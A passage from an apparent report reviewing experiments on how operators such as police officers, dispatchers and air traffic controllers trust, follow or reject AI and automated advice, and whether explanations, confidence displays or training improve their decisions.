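Officers trusted advice more when it matched what they already thought, by 0.377 points (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.62, p = 0.003), a modest difference of about a third of a standard deviation. Even contrary advice scored well above the trust scale's midpoint of 4, so Selten and colleagues overstate the result when they write that officers trust only the recommendations that confirm their existing views.

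Each extra point of trust in a recommendation went with about 28% higher odds that the officer followed it (p = 0.045). The article does not compare how often officers followed advice that fitted professional judgment and advice that contradicted it, but its regression results imply that they followed 170 of the 294 recommendations. Only 132 of the 294 fitted professional judgment, so officers must have followed at least 38 of the 162 that contradicted it.

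The experiment has other limits as well.

- Neither place was the right answer, so a low rating for contrary advice could be a mistake or good sense.
- Nobody recorded which place each officer would have chosen before seeing the advice. The researchers labelled advice as fitting or contrary on the basis of interviews with other officers, and the participants agreed with those labels only in part. A fifth group chose without any advice, which would have given a useful baseline, but the researchers left it out of the analysis because it did not test their hypotheses.
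- Among officers who saw no explanation, those with fitting advice also reported more trust in technology generally (5.60 against 5.03). This may account for some of the gap. Among officers who saw an explanation, general trust was almost equal and the gap was 0.27 points instead of 0.53.

The explanations raised trust by 0.133 points, which chance could easily produce (p = 0.328). Selten and colleagues infer that professional judgment matters far more than explanation. But the confidence interval runs from −0.13 to 0.40, so the true effect of explaining could be as large as the measured effect of fit with professional judgment. The explanations also contained very little information. For example, officers would already know that robbers often flee by the motorway. Still, a later study of predictive policing, *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*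 (2025), tried several forms of explanation on 12 experts and 180 lay people, and none produced appropriate trust.

### When doubting contrary advice is reasonable

A person who trusts an adviser less after a disagreement isn't necessarily biased. Suppose an operator must choose between A and B and is 80% sure of A. The adviser is new and equally likely to be good (right 90% of the time) or useless (right half the time). It recommends B.

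In 1,000 such cases, A is right in 800 and B in 200. The good adviser handles half of them and recommends B in 130, correctly in 90. The useless adviser handles the other half and recommends B in 250, correctly in 50. The operator therefore sees B recommended in 380 cases. B is right in 140 of these (37%), so the operator should stay with A. The good adviser made 130 of the 380 recommendations (34%), so the operator should also lower the estimated chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 34%.

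The same result follows from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence. Averaged over the two possibilities, the adviser is right 70% of the time, so

$$P(\text{B is right} \mid \text{advice is B}) = \frac{0.2 \times 0.7}{0.2 \times 0.7 + 0.8 \times 0.3} \approx 0.37$$

The calculation holds only if operators who feel 80% sure are right 80% of the time. If they are right only 60% of the time, the 0.2 and 0.8 become 0.4 and 0.6, the chance that B is right rises to 61%, and the operator should switch. An operator who doesn't switch has reasoned correctly but overestimated their own accuracy. In this example, operators should follow contrary advice whenever their own chance of being right is below 70%, the adviser's average accuracy.

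Misplaced confidence does more damage over time if the operator never learns who was right. Suppose the adviser is the good one, and the operator feels 80% sure on every case but is right on only 60%. If their errors are independent, they will disagree on about 42 cases in 100. The operator expects to disagree with a good adviser on 26 cases and with a useless one on 50. Since 42 is closer to 50, an operator who reasons correctly from those expectations will conclude after 100 cases that the adviser has less than a 1% chance of being good. With a realistic confidence of 60%, the same operator would put that chance at 78%.

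Some of the Dutch officers may have reasoned in this way. An officer who is nearly certain that the robbers will take the motorway has reason to rate a system lower if it recommends the other road. A police force could use records of where suspects went to check whether this certainty is justified. Training can then address any gap between confidence and accuracy by having operators state their confidence on cases with known answers and showing them how often they were right.

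### Remembered false alarms

Operators judge a system's accuracy largely from memory, and they probably remember false alarms more easily than correct ones. A dispatcher will remember sending a full response to a patient with a stomach bug, but is less likely to remember an alert that confirmed what they already suspected.

Stephen Dixon, Christopher Wickens and Jason McCarley tested the effect of false alarms in *On the Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2007). They had 32 students perform a tracking task while monitoring a system with the help of an automated warning. For some students the warning tended to give false alarms, and for others it tended to miss real faults. False alarms harmed performance more than misses did. Students who had many false alarms responded less readily to alerts and were also less willing to treat silence as a sign that all was well. Misses seemed to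 affect only how students treated silence.

If dispatchers react the same way, the extra false alarms from a low alert threshold may lead them to discount true alerts too.

Experienced operators do not always react this way. In *False Alerts in Air Traffic Control Conflict Alerting System* (2009), Wickens, Stephen Rice and colleagues examined 495 real alerts at American air traffic control centres, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered, but there was no evidence that they ignored true ones or reacted more slowly. They had often turned the aircraft before the alert sounded. These controllers could see the traffic and judge for themselves whether each alert was true. A dispatcher can't see the patient, so the students' results may be the better guide to what happens on a call.

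### An error at the start

Algorithm aversion can begin when people see an algorithm make a single mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey named it in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In five experiments, they asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. People who had first watched the model make forecasts, and so had seen it err, were less likely to bet on it than people who had not, even when they had also seen it beat the human. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

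Westin, Borst and Hilburn, in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors Affecting Automation Acceptance*, draw a similar conclusion from earlier research: people often trust a machine more than a human adviser at first, but forgive its errors less. Trust in a new tool may therefore drop more in the first weeks than trust in a new colleague would.

In *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust and the Impact of First Impressions with Intelligent Systems* (2020), Mahsan Nourani, Joanie King and Eric Ragan varied when participants reviewing an image classifier's output saw its errors. Overall accuracy was the same for everyone, but some participants saw the errors at the beginning and others at the end. Subject experts who saw the errors first trusted the system less throughout, while those who first saw it succeed adjusted their trust as they went along. Novices relied on it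 too much because they lacked the knowledge to spot its errors.

An early error should matter a lot at first. In the example above, one known mistake on the first case should cut the chance that the adviser is good from 50% to 17%. But nine correct answers after that should raise it to about 98%, the same as if the mistake had come last. So if the order still has an effect after that, it is a sign that something has gone wrong. The operator may, for example, have stopped looking at the advice after the first mistake and never seen the nine correct answers. Nourani and colleagues measured trust, so their study does not show how much worse experts' decisions would have been.

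### Advice that departs from the operator's usual method

Operators may also reject workable advice because they would have solved the problem differently. Researchers in air traffic control use the term *strategic conformance* for the match between a machine's way of solving a problem and the operator's. They can study it easily because controllers usually have several ways to separate two aircraft that are on course to pass too close, such as turning one behind the other or slowing one down.

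*Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies* (Westin, Borst and Hilburn, 2013) first reported an experiment with 16 professional controllers, and *Strategic Conformance* (Westin, 2017) gives the full results. The controllers first resolved simulated conflicts by hand while the researchers recorded their solutions. Later they faced the same conflicts with what they believed was automated advice. Half of the recommendations replayed the controller's own solutions, and the other half were different solutions from a colleague. The researchers told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though not necessarily in the best way. None of the controllers recognized their own solutions.

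They accepted 75.0% of the recommendations that matched their own solution and 56.6% of those that did not (p = 0.005). They took about a second longer to respond to the ones that did not match. Both kinds of advice separated the aircraft, so the 18-point gap seems to come from the difference in method rather than from doubts about whether the advice would work.

Traffic complexity affected acceptance almost as much as method did. Controllers accepted 74.6% of the advice in complex traffic and 57.0% in simple traffic. Westin suggests that under time pressure they may not have evaluated the advice fully. If so, the busiest operators may seem the most willing to use a tool only because they check its advice least.

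#### Rejecting one's own solutions

Controllers rejected 64 of the 256 replays, a quarter of their own solutions, which was the oddest finding. Each replay used the controller's own method, at least from the earlier occasion. A service that saw operators reject that much sound advice, without knowing whose method it was, might blame aversion to machines or a clash of methods.

Westin and colleagues looked for the cause in a follow-up with 14 Swedish controllers, nine of them trainees. One possible cause was that controllers were inconsistent in their own solutions. When the same conflict came up four times, ten controllers solved it consistently by at least one of the researchers' four definitions, but only three turned the same aircraft to the right every time. A controller may therefore find a solution they chose last month unfamiliar.

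Controllers might also reject advice because they dislike getting it from a machine. Five experienced controllers saw some advice labelled as coming from another controller and some as coming from automation. They accepted 19 of 20 recommendations, so there were almost no rejections to compare between the two labels. In a questionnaire, controllers rated the solutions labelled as human as slightly safer and closer to their own, although the solutions were identical. Two of the six who answered said they had accepted advice they disagreed with, so acceptance doesn't always indicate agreement. Rejection doesn't always indicate disagreement either, because people's own choices can be inconsistent.

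Later results cast doubt on whether matching advice to an operator's style reliably raises acceptance. The nine trainees accepted 77.8% of the advice that matched their style and 66.7% of the advice that didn't, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Westin, Borst and colleagues, in *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, then tested 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden with advice based on their own style, their group's style, or a calculated optimum. Controllers agreed most with the calculated optimum in one Italian scenario and least with it in one of the Swedish scenarios. The researchers had to infer each controller's style for a given conflict from only six recorded solutions, and most controllers had varied their approach.

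Controllers did tend to respond better to the optimised advice when it matched one of their preferences, aiming for about the same distance between aircraft as they liked to leave themselves. Dispatchers might likewise accept a recommendation more readily if it allows as much margin for doubt about a patient as they would. Building software around each dispatcher's habits would be hasty on this evidence, particularly since those habits include mistakes.

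### Cadets who resisted wrong advice

The police and air traffic experiments mostly concern people who reject a machine's advice. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) also measured how often people follow advice that is wrong. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were aged 25 or under and had attended university.

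Participants had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice that the experiment attributed to either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could accept or ignore it. Unlike the police experiment, this one had right answers and recorded participants' judgments before they saw the advice. The main comparison uses the easier rounds, in which participants could check the answer against a guide.

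| Share of easier rounds with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to wrong advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch to right advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Cadets were less than half as likely as the public to switch to a wrong answer (p < 0.001). The percentages in the table are of all these rounds, but the AI's advice was wrong in only about half of them. For the rounds with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time (95% confidence interval 4.4% to 12.1%) and the public 18.2% (15.0% to 21.3%). These estimates are adjusted for age, sex, attitudes to AI, knowledge of AI and skill in the practice rounds.

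The second row is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues count it as algorithm aversion and conclude that the cadets' advantage did not extend to accepting good advice. But the advice was right in only about half of the rounds, so 44% would mean that cadets rejected nearly nine in ten correct recommendations. They had identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, so in most of these rounds they probably already had the right answer and no reason to switch. The count seems to include those rounds. If so, neither the 44% figure nor the finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias shows much about under-reliance.

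Cadets also responded more than the public to how well tested the adviser was said to be. They changed their answer in 8.5% of rounds when told the adviser had been extensively tested and in 4.6% when told it was still in testing. The public switched about equally often in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). Whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm made little difference to the cadets. Giving more weight to a tested adviser looks like good judgment, but it could not have helped them here, because the accuracy of the advice was set at random regardless of the description.

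#### Why the result does not show that training works

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education may explain the difference but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. West Point selects its students, so the cadets were not randomly assigned to a military education. They were much better at the task from the start, with 77% correct during practice against 52% for the public. They were also mostly men (72%, against 43% of the public) and all came from one institution, whereas the public sample spanned countries from Sweden to China.

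Timing is another problem, because the public took part in 2022 and the cadets in May 2025, after AI chatbots had become widely familiar. Kahn and colleagues argue that the average person's understanding had not changed enough to matter, but they did not test this with a new public sample.

Their statistical adjustment also gives little reason to think that AI education caused the difference. Cadets scored higher on knowledge of and experience with AI, but those scores did not predict who followed wrong advice once the analysis accounted for which group people were in. Something else about the cadets, such as confidence in a task they were good at, may explain the difference. To test the effect of training, an academy would have to train a random half of its cadets and then compare the two halves.

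### Experienced pilots and civil servants

*Confiance et biais d’automatisation* (Marchand, Maille and colleagues, 2024) compared 37 French student military pilots with 37 operational pilots and navigators. In a simulated ground attack, each participant saw two conflicting images of a possible target, one from a human controller on the ground and one from an AI-equipped drone. The screen gave each source a reliability of 20%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and participants had five seconds to choose between them. If experience simply made people averse to machines, the operational group would choose the controller's image even when the drone was rated more reliable.

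| Share of choices for the more reliable source | Students | Operational aircrew |
|---|---|---|
| Human more reliable | 76% | 89% |
| AI more reliable | 63% | 72% |

When the human and the AI had the same stated reliability, students chose the human 60% of the time and operational aircrew did so 71% of the time. The difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but Marchand and colleagues had expected the older group to favour the AI. Preferring the human did no harm in those cases, since neither source was better.

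The operational aircrew favoured the human when the human and the AI were equally reliable, but overall they followed the reliability figures more closely than the students did. When the AI was more reliable, they still chose the human 28% of the time. The groups differed in age as well as experience, and all the participants were men. Neither image was the correct target, so the study measures preferences rather than accuracy. It suggests that experienced operators will use a plain statement of reliability, although the Swedish dispatchers seemed to make little use of the red and orange markings.

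The evidence on civil servants is also mixed. Selten and colleagues support their own finding by citing *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2022), in which Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc describe three Dutch experiments on what they call *selective adherence*, following advice when it matches a stereotype about a group. In one experiment, the 904 participants were more likely to follow such advice, and it made no significant difference whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. But the pattern did not appear when the researchers repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants.

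Alon-Barkat and Busuioc think the civil servants were more careful because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on an algorithm that produced discriminatory results when investigating families who received childcare benefits. Their explanation is plausible, but the experiment had no group of civil servants from before the scandal. The work does not prove that officials accept advice selectively. None of the three experiments found that people gave more weight to an algorithm than to a human expert.

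### Telling the causes apart

A service can tell most of these causes apart with one practice session and a few additions to its log. No study has tested the whole procedure below, but each step measures something that the experiments above used or lacked.

1. Give operators seeded cases without advice and ask how sure they are of each answer. Compare their confidence with their results.
2. Give them further cases and record a first judgment, the advice and the final decision. Include enough wrong advice to see whether they resist it.
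3. Repeat a few cases under changed conditions. Show the same advice as coming from a colleague or from the software, and show some operators their own earlier solution as if it were the machine's.
4. Ask operators how often they think the system is right, which of its errors they remember, and whether they have ever accepted advice they disagreed with.
5. In live use, log every recommendation, the response to it, the time taken and the eventual outcome. Offer a short list of reasons for overruling the advice, with an option for facts the software did not have.

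| Likely cause | Pattern to look for |
|---|---|
| Misplaced self-confidence | Operators feel 80% sure but are right far less often, and reject correct advice when they feel surest |
| Remembered false alarms | Their estimate of the system's accuracy is too low, and they follow fewer alerts after a run of false ones |
| An early error | Operators who met an error in their first days follow less advice than colleagues who met the same number later |
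| An unfamiliar method | They reject workable advice but accept their own solution to the same case |
| Distrust of machines | They follow the same advice more often when it seems to come from a colleague |
| Better information | They are usually right when they overrule the system, and can name a fact it lacked |
| Automation bias | They give up correct first judgments for wrong advice, or accept advice too quickly to have checked it |

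Several causes can operate at once. For example, an overconfident operator will tend to remember disagreements as the machine's errors, so the service should look at self-confidence first. It should also pool results across a team before drawing conclusions about anyone, because one person will meet too few wrong recommendations in a session to show a clear pattern. It should likewise allow for chance when interpreting the replays, since controllers rejected a quarter of their own solutions.

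A service should check operators' stated reasons against outcomes. Suppose dispatchers often say they overrode the software because they knew the address or had spoken to the caller before. If those overrides are right more often than others, the service should find a way to get that knowledge into the software. If not, the dispatchers may have come up with the reason after they had decided.

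## Deciding whether to add explanations or confidence displays

When operators reject good advice, experiments give little support for adding explanations to the software and somewhat more for adding confidence displays. Explanations have often changed how people feel about advice, or how much of it they follow, without helping them tell good advice from bad. Either change would reach every dispatcher on the same shift, so a service may be tempted to make it before training anyone.

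### Kinds of explanation

Suppose the software advises a dispatcher to treat a call as a cardiac arrest. The screen could add any of the following:

- Reasons for this case, such as that the patient is gasping and does not respond to shaking.
- A general account of how the system works, such as that it learned from recordings of past calls and does worse when the line is bad.
- Highlighted inputs, which mark the words in the transcript that raised the score most.
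- A contrast with the rejected option, such as that the score would have stayed too low for an alert if the caller had described normal breathing.
- Fluent text from a language model, which argues for the recommendation in a paragraph or two.

Engineers can usually derive the first four from the way the software works, but fluent text is different. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Narrative AI Advantage* that a language model produces both its recommendation and its reasons by predicting likely words. The reasons are a plausible justification rather than a record of how the model reached its answer, so they can read just as well when the answer is wrong.

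Highlighted inputs can mislead people too. In a 2024 study by Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues, people overruled an AI 4.5 percentage points more often when the highlights pointed to gender than to details relevant to the task. Participants suspected bias, but according to Texas McCombs' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, those overrides were no more accurate than the others.

### Trust, understanding and decisions

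Many organisations add explanations to win trust. *Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, cites a figure that 85% of businesses consider transparency critical to winning consumers' trust. A service might instead want its operators to understand the system well enough to predict its advice on a new case. Or it might want them to make better decisions.

An explanation can achieve one of these goals and miss the others. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Kozuch Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Martens and colleagues used a language model to turn technical explanations into stories. People found the stories more convincing about nine times in ten, and tended to understand the model's reasoning much better. But the stories did not affect whether people's decisions agreed with the model's.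 A dispatcher may likewise learn why the software raised an alert and still not know whether the patient's heart has stopped.

### Retired officers choosing where to patrol

Mehrotra, van Delden and colleagues (2025), in *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system*, compared forms of explanation for people deciding where to send a police patrol. They recruited 12 Dutch officers who had retired within the previous five years, mostly from senior posts, and 180 lay people from an online platform. Participants read investigation notes, with diary entries and intelligence from other units, and chose a hotspot on a map. An AI assistant then recommended a hotspot before they made their final choice. After a trial round, they played eight rounds with a three-minute limit, gaining ten points for a right choice and losing ten for a wrong one. The assistant was wrong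 in four of the eight rounds.

Some participants saw only the recommendation. Others also saw a text explanation, a visual one with the same information, or both. The explanations included a confidence percentage, the weight of the main factors (such as past crime and geography), and a similar case from police records.

Officers who saw the combined explanation reported more trust, averaging 60.98 on a scale from −100 to +100, compared with 41.23 for the other officers, but their decisions were no better. Each of the four versions had only about three of the 12 officers, and Mehrotra and colleagues report no significance test for these results. One unusually trusting officer could account for much of the gap in trust, and a real effect on decisions could easily have gone undetected.

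The results for lay participants are firmer because 45 people used each version. No form of explanation detectably changed their trust (p = 0.479) or how well they told right advice from wrong, but they rated the visual and combined explanations as more useful than no explanation.

Officers chose the right hotspot in about four of eight rounds on average, and lay people in about three. Always following the assistant would have produced four correct choices, and always following the notes five. Mehrotra and colleagues had decided in advance which source would be right in each round. The notes were right in all four rounds in which they gave the participant good knowledge of the area, but in only one of the other four. The assistant was right half the time, whether its data on the area were good or poor. Participants could therefore have got six rounds right by following the notes in areas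 they knew well and the assistant elsewhere. To do that, they had to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, and an explanation of the assistant's choice could do little to teach them how.

Some officers objected to any use of AI in predictive policing. One called it "fundamentally wrong", and the remark about bias in the study's title came from another. An officer who thinks past arrests reflect where police used to patrol has no reason to change that view after learning how much weight the software gives those arrests.

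### When checking is cheaper than solving

The leading account of why explanations fail is that they take too much effort to check. In Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?*, Helena Vasconcelos argues that people are more likely to engage with an explanation if it is simpler than the task. In one experiment Vasconcelos describes, an AI summarised a passage and explained its summary. Checking the explanation was as hard as reading the passage, so people accepted the AI's answer.

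Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the idea in 2023 with mazes. An AI suggested an exit, and some participants also saw the path to it. These explanations reduced over-reliance on the AI in hard mazes, where following a marked path is much quicker than finding one, but not in easy mazes, where people could find the way themselves.

Suppose a tool gives dispatchers 100 recommendations, 20 of which are wrong. If they rework every case, spending a minute on each, and catch ten of the errors, they spend ten minutes per error caught. Now suppose each alert also replays the few seconds of sound that triggered it. If dispatchers can then check a case in six seconds and still catch ten errors, they spend one minute per error caught. The replay is useless if checking it takes as long as reworking the case, or if the sound is as convincing in false alerts as in true ones.

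A mushroom experiment that Marusich and colleagues cite fits this account. In the study, which Leichtmann and colleagues reported in 2024, more than 300 visitors to an Austrian art festival used advice from an app to decide which mushrooms were safe to eat. Those who also saw visual explanations, including pictures of similar mushrooms, made better decisions, although their trust did not rise measurably. Most people cannot identify a mushroom without help, but they can compare one with a picture in seconds.

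Marusich and colleagues found no such benefit in an experiment for the US Army Research Laboratory. They gave 320 people tables of facts and asked them to predict whether a student would pass a class or whether someone earned more than a certain income. Everyone saw a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o, and three-quarters also saw a written explanation. The explanations made no detectable difference to accuracy (p = 0.44). This also fits the account, because an explanation could do little more than repeat facts from the table. For example, people could check that a student had never failed a class, but that wouldn't tell them whether the student would pass this one.

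Patrol hotspots are just as hard to verify. Twelve of the lay people in the policing study wrote that they followed the assistant's advice when an explanation was hard to understand, because checking whether it was right took too much effort.

### Known reasons and unread ones

Experts may also gain nothing from an explanation because they already know what it contains. That could be why the serving Dutch officers' trust hardly changed when the system added a reason. Half of the retired officers in Mehrotra's study wrote that they did their own reasoning before looking at the recommendation. One of them valued an explanation for mentioning a military unit in the area, because police would have to cooperate with that unit. A short fact the officer doesn't know may help more than a full account of the reasoning.

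Another possibility is that people don't read explanations properly. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos suggested that people mostly use mental shortcuts rather than analysing each explanation. In *Employees Aren't Questioning AI Advice Enough*, Rand (2026) describes a study in which Alex Chan of Harvard Business School had people act as loan officers and review real requests for $10,000. They often chose not to see why the AI had rated one borrower as riskier than another, although the answer could have revealed whether race or gender played a part. They were most likely to skip the explanation when their bonus depended on repayment, which gave them a motive to ignore it. Dispatchers on live calls may skip explanations simply because they have no time to read them.

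An explanation can also make people too sure that they understand the system. Timothy DeStefano, Katherine Kellogg and colleagues describe a field experiment at a fashion company in *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (2022). When staff were uncertain how much stock each store needed, they accepted fewer recommendations from an algorithm they could interpret than from an equally good one they could not, and they performed worse. People who believed they could see how the algorithm worked were more willing to overrule it, often wrongly. Experienced dispatchers could make the same mistake, which would add to under-reliance.

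The right remedy depends on which of these accounts is correct, and a practice session can help the service find out. The service can make operators click to open the explanation, log who does, and ask them afterwards whether it contained anything new.

### Fluent reasons and missed errors

Reports in 2026 that AI explanations can make decisions worse go back to an experiment by Lane and colleagues at MIT Solve, a programme that funds social enterprises. The 228 participants used five criteria to pass or reject 48 submissions to a health competition, with two and a half minutes for each. Each person worked under two of three conditions: alone, with only a recommendation from GPT-4, or with the recommendation and written reasons.

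| Share of decisions that matched the AI's | Alone | Bare recommendation | With written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submissions | 54% | 73% | 75% |
| AI recommended passing | 78% | 88% | 88% |
| AI recommended rejecting | 38% | about 60% | about 65% |

The bare recommendation did most of the persuading. Written reasons raised agreement by only two points overall, and only when the AI recommended rejection.

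The AI's reasons had the most influence where screeners could not check them. Three of the criteria were factual, such as whether a product had reached the prototype stage, and written reasons made no significant difference to rejections on these grounds. The other two were matters of opinion, such as whether a submission deserved an outside reviewer's time, and here screeners followed the AI 12 percentage points more often when it gave reasons. When the AI rejected a submission on factual grounds, screeners who clicked around more were more likely to overrule it, especially if they had been given written reasons. This fits the account based on the effort of checking, though people may also click more because they already doubt the advice.

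They can't have read all the reasons, which ran to about 200 words per criterion, or 1,000 words per submission. Most people would need around four minutes to read that much.

Whether the extra rejections were mistakes depends on the benchmark, which Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment* describes as a panel of four experts. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) analyzed 3,002 decisions and concluded that both kinds of AI help improved on unaided screening, but that written reasons added nothing to a bare recommendation. Their 2026 revision, quoted in Wright's *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (2026), found that bare recommendations improved decisions while recommendations with reasons did not. The researchers say that screeners relied on the text instead of checking independently,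 and so made fewer "productive overrides", in which a person spots wrong advice and rejects it. As a result, screeners turned down more proposals that the experts would have passed.

The versions agree that advice with written reasons is no better than advice alone, but they differ on whether it is better than no advice. Wright describes all 228 participants as experienced evaluators, but 156 were students or recent graduates. A screener who disagrees with four experts about a promising idea also makes a different kind of error from a dispatcher who misses a cardiac arrest.

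The army experiment used tasks with correct answers and had similar results. People followed the AI more often when they saw a neutrally worded explanation with the prediction than when they saw the prediction alone (p = 0.03). In an exploratory analysis, Marusich and colleagues found that much of the increase came from people following wrong predictions. Extremely persuasive text affected reliance less than neutral text did, perhaps because readers found it unconvincing, so asking a model to write neutrally doesn't keep people from following wrong predictions. The explanations came from a model accessed in March 2025, but the researchers compared them with text from newer models and expect similar results.

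For a dispatcher, the closest equivalent to a rejection is advice not to send an ambulance. A dispatcher who reads a fluent explanation of why jaw pain is probably a dental problem could fail to ask about sweating, a possible sign of a heart attack.

### Why citizens may respond differently

Explanations raised trust among members of the public in the Netherlands. *Explanations Increase Citizen Trust in Police Algorithmic Recommender Systems* (2025) describes two survey experiments with a mock version of a system that the Dutch police use to advise citizens. In the first, with 717 people, the researchers explained the procedure, the reasons for the recommendation, or both. Every kind of explanation raised trust and made people more likely to follow the recommendation. The second, with 1,005 people, tested specific instructions for getting the outcome a person wanted. The researchers conclude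 that explanations in any form raise trust, possibly because citizens see that the authorities have made an effort.

A citizen using a police service usually has little experience to compare with the recommendation and may mainly want to know that the police took the matter seriously, so evidence of effort may be reassuring. An officer has a different answer in mind and needs to know which is right, and evidence of effort doesn't help with that decision.

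Expertise can't fully explain the difference, because explanations did not raise trust among the 180 lay people in the patrol study. They were playing officers and had their own notes to weigh against the advice. How people have to use a recommendation may matter as much as their expertise.

A police force can therefore have good reasons to explain a recommendation to the person it affects, who may want to challenge it, without showing that explanation to the officer who decides. It can also store explanations for audits and complaints without displaying them during a call.

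### What a confidence figure should do

A confidence display shows how likely the advice is to be right. It is *calibrated* if the figures match results, so that advice marked 80% is right 80% of the time. It must also vary from case to case, since operators who already know the average accuracy learn nothing from a constant 75%.

Operators can then weigh contrary advice case by case instead of relying on the software's average accuracy. When there are two options and their own confidence is realistic, they should switch only if the software's displayed confidence is higher than their own.

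For example, a dispatcher who is right on 70% of calls gets advice on 100 calls. Half of the advice has a confidence of 90% and half 60%, so it is right on 75 calls. Following all of it gives 75 correct decisions. Following only the 90% advice and deciding the other calls alone gives 45 plus 35, or 80. A dispatcher who treats both confidence levels alike loses that gain, as the Swedish dispatchers seem to have done with their red and orange markings.

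Even an accurate confidence figure can lead dispatchers to dismiss alerts when the emergency is rare. Most of Copenhagen's cardiac arrest alerts would have shown a low percentage, and a dispatcher might take 18% as a reason to move on. Because cardiac arrest is so serious, the screen should also suggest an action, such as asking again about the patient's breathing.

### Evidence on confidence displays

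In a 2024 experiment, Marusich's group found that people made better decisions when they saw how uncertain a prediction was than when they saw the prediction alone. Written explanations did not help in the later test, even though it drew on the same set of students and incomes. The two experiments did not directly compare uncertainty information with written explanations.

In a more recent experiment, Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues did compare them, measuring how often people caught an AI's mistakes. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) gives the rates as 16.2% with a fluent explanation and 37.5% with only the model's estimate of its chance of being right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers warned of a "Persuasion Paradox". In their August 2026 revision, they reported that the differences between the four kinds of support they tested fell just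 short of significance (p = 0.055), and they now conclude that no single kind works for every task. A doubling of the catch rate would be valuable if it were real, but the evidence is not yet strong enough to justify designing a control room around it.

Wording can also distort confidence. Steyvers and colleagues showed in 2025 that people overestimate a language model's accuracy when it explains its answers. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no better. The gap between perceived and actual accuracy narrowed when the wording reflected the model's uncertainty. The same year, Bo and colleagues tested ways to curb reliance on language models, including highlighting uncertain text. According to Marusich and colleagues' summary, some of these measures reduced over-reliance but slowed decisions. The extra seconds matter on a cardiac arrest call, though a loan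 officer may be able to spare them.

The confidence scores may also be unreliable, particularly when a language model writes them. In the MIT Solve experiment, GPT-4 gave a percentage for each criterion after writing its reasons, so the text could influence the number. The same submission could get a different percentage on another run. Lane and colleagues warn that these scores are not true probabilities. A service can check a display by collecting past cases marked at around 80% and counting how many were right. Operators can learn to correct for a misleading score, but fixing the score first is better.

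### A test before either goes on screen

A service should add an explanation or a confidence figure only if a test that includes deliberately wrong advice shows that operators make better decisions with it. The test needs at least two randomly assigned groups of operators who see the same cases, one group with the addition and one without. It should also record how long operators take and, where possible, their first judgments.

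Suppose a service tests three displays on 100 cases and makes the advice wrong in 40 of them. The results below are invented.

| | Bare advice | With explanation | With confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice (of 60) | 48 | 54 | 51 |
| Rejected wrong advice (of 40) | 24 | 16 | 30 |
| Right decisions in the test (of 100) | 72 | 70 | 81 |
| Expected right decisions per 100 live cases, with 10 wrong recommendations | 78 | 85 | 84 |

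In the test, the explanation makes operators' decisions worse, and the confidence figure works much better. In live use, where only one recommendation in ten is wrong, the explanation works slightly better than the confidence figure, because operators follow more of the good advice and this makes up for the errors they miss. A service therefore has to reweight its test results to match the tool's real error rate.

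It also has to decide how much harm each kind of error does. Per 100 live cases, operators with the explanation would follow 6 wrong recommendations and reject 9 right ones. With the confidence figure, they would follow 2.5 wrong ones and reject 13.5 right ones. The confidence figure is the better choice if following wrong advice does more than about 1.3 times as much harm as rejecting right advice. This is almost certainly the case when the advice is to send no ambulance.

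A service needs about 170 decisions on wrong recommendations for each display it tests. That gives it an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 65% in the share of wrong recommendations that operators reject. It needs more decisions if they all come from the same few people, because one person's decisions tend to be similar. Twenty dispatchers per display, with ten wrong recommendations each, would be a reasonable minimum. A smaller service could pool its results with others that use the same software, and show the advice without explanations or confidence displays until the results are in.

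## Courses, warnings and practice on system errors

A service can change how operators use AI advice without changing its screens. It can send them on a course about AI, warn them that the software makes mistakes, or let them practise on cases in which it does. Practice on errors has the best evidence, although that evidence comes from engineering students looking after a simulated spacecraft. Courses and warnings have had mixed results, and one short lesson led people to reject more good advice.

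### General courses on AI

A general course teaches how AI systems work, where they tend to fail and how to question them, but does not cover the specific tool the operator uses. A trial with doctors in Pakistan could be read as evidence that even a long course fails. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. In the summer of 2025, they had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. Half of the physicians got error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

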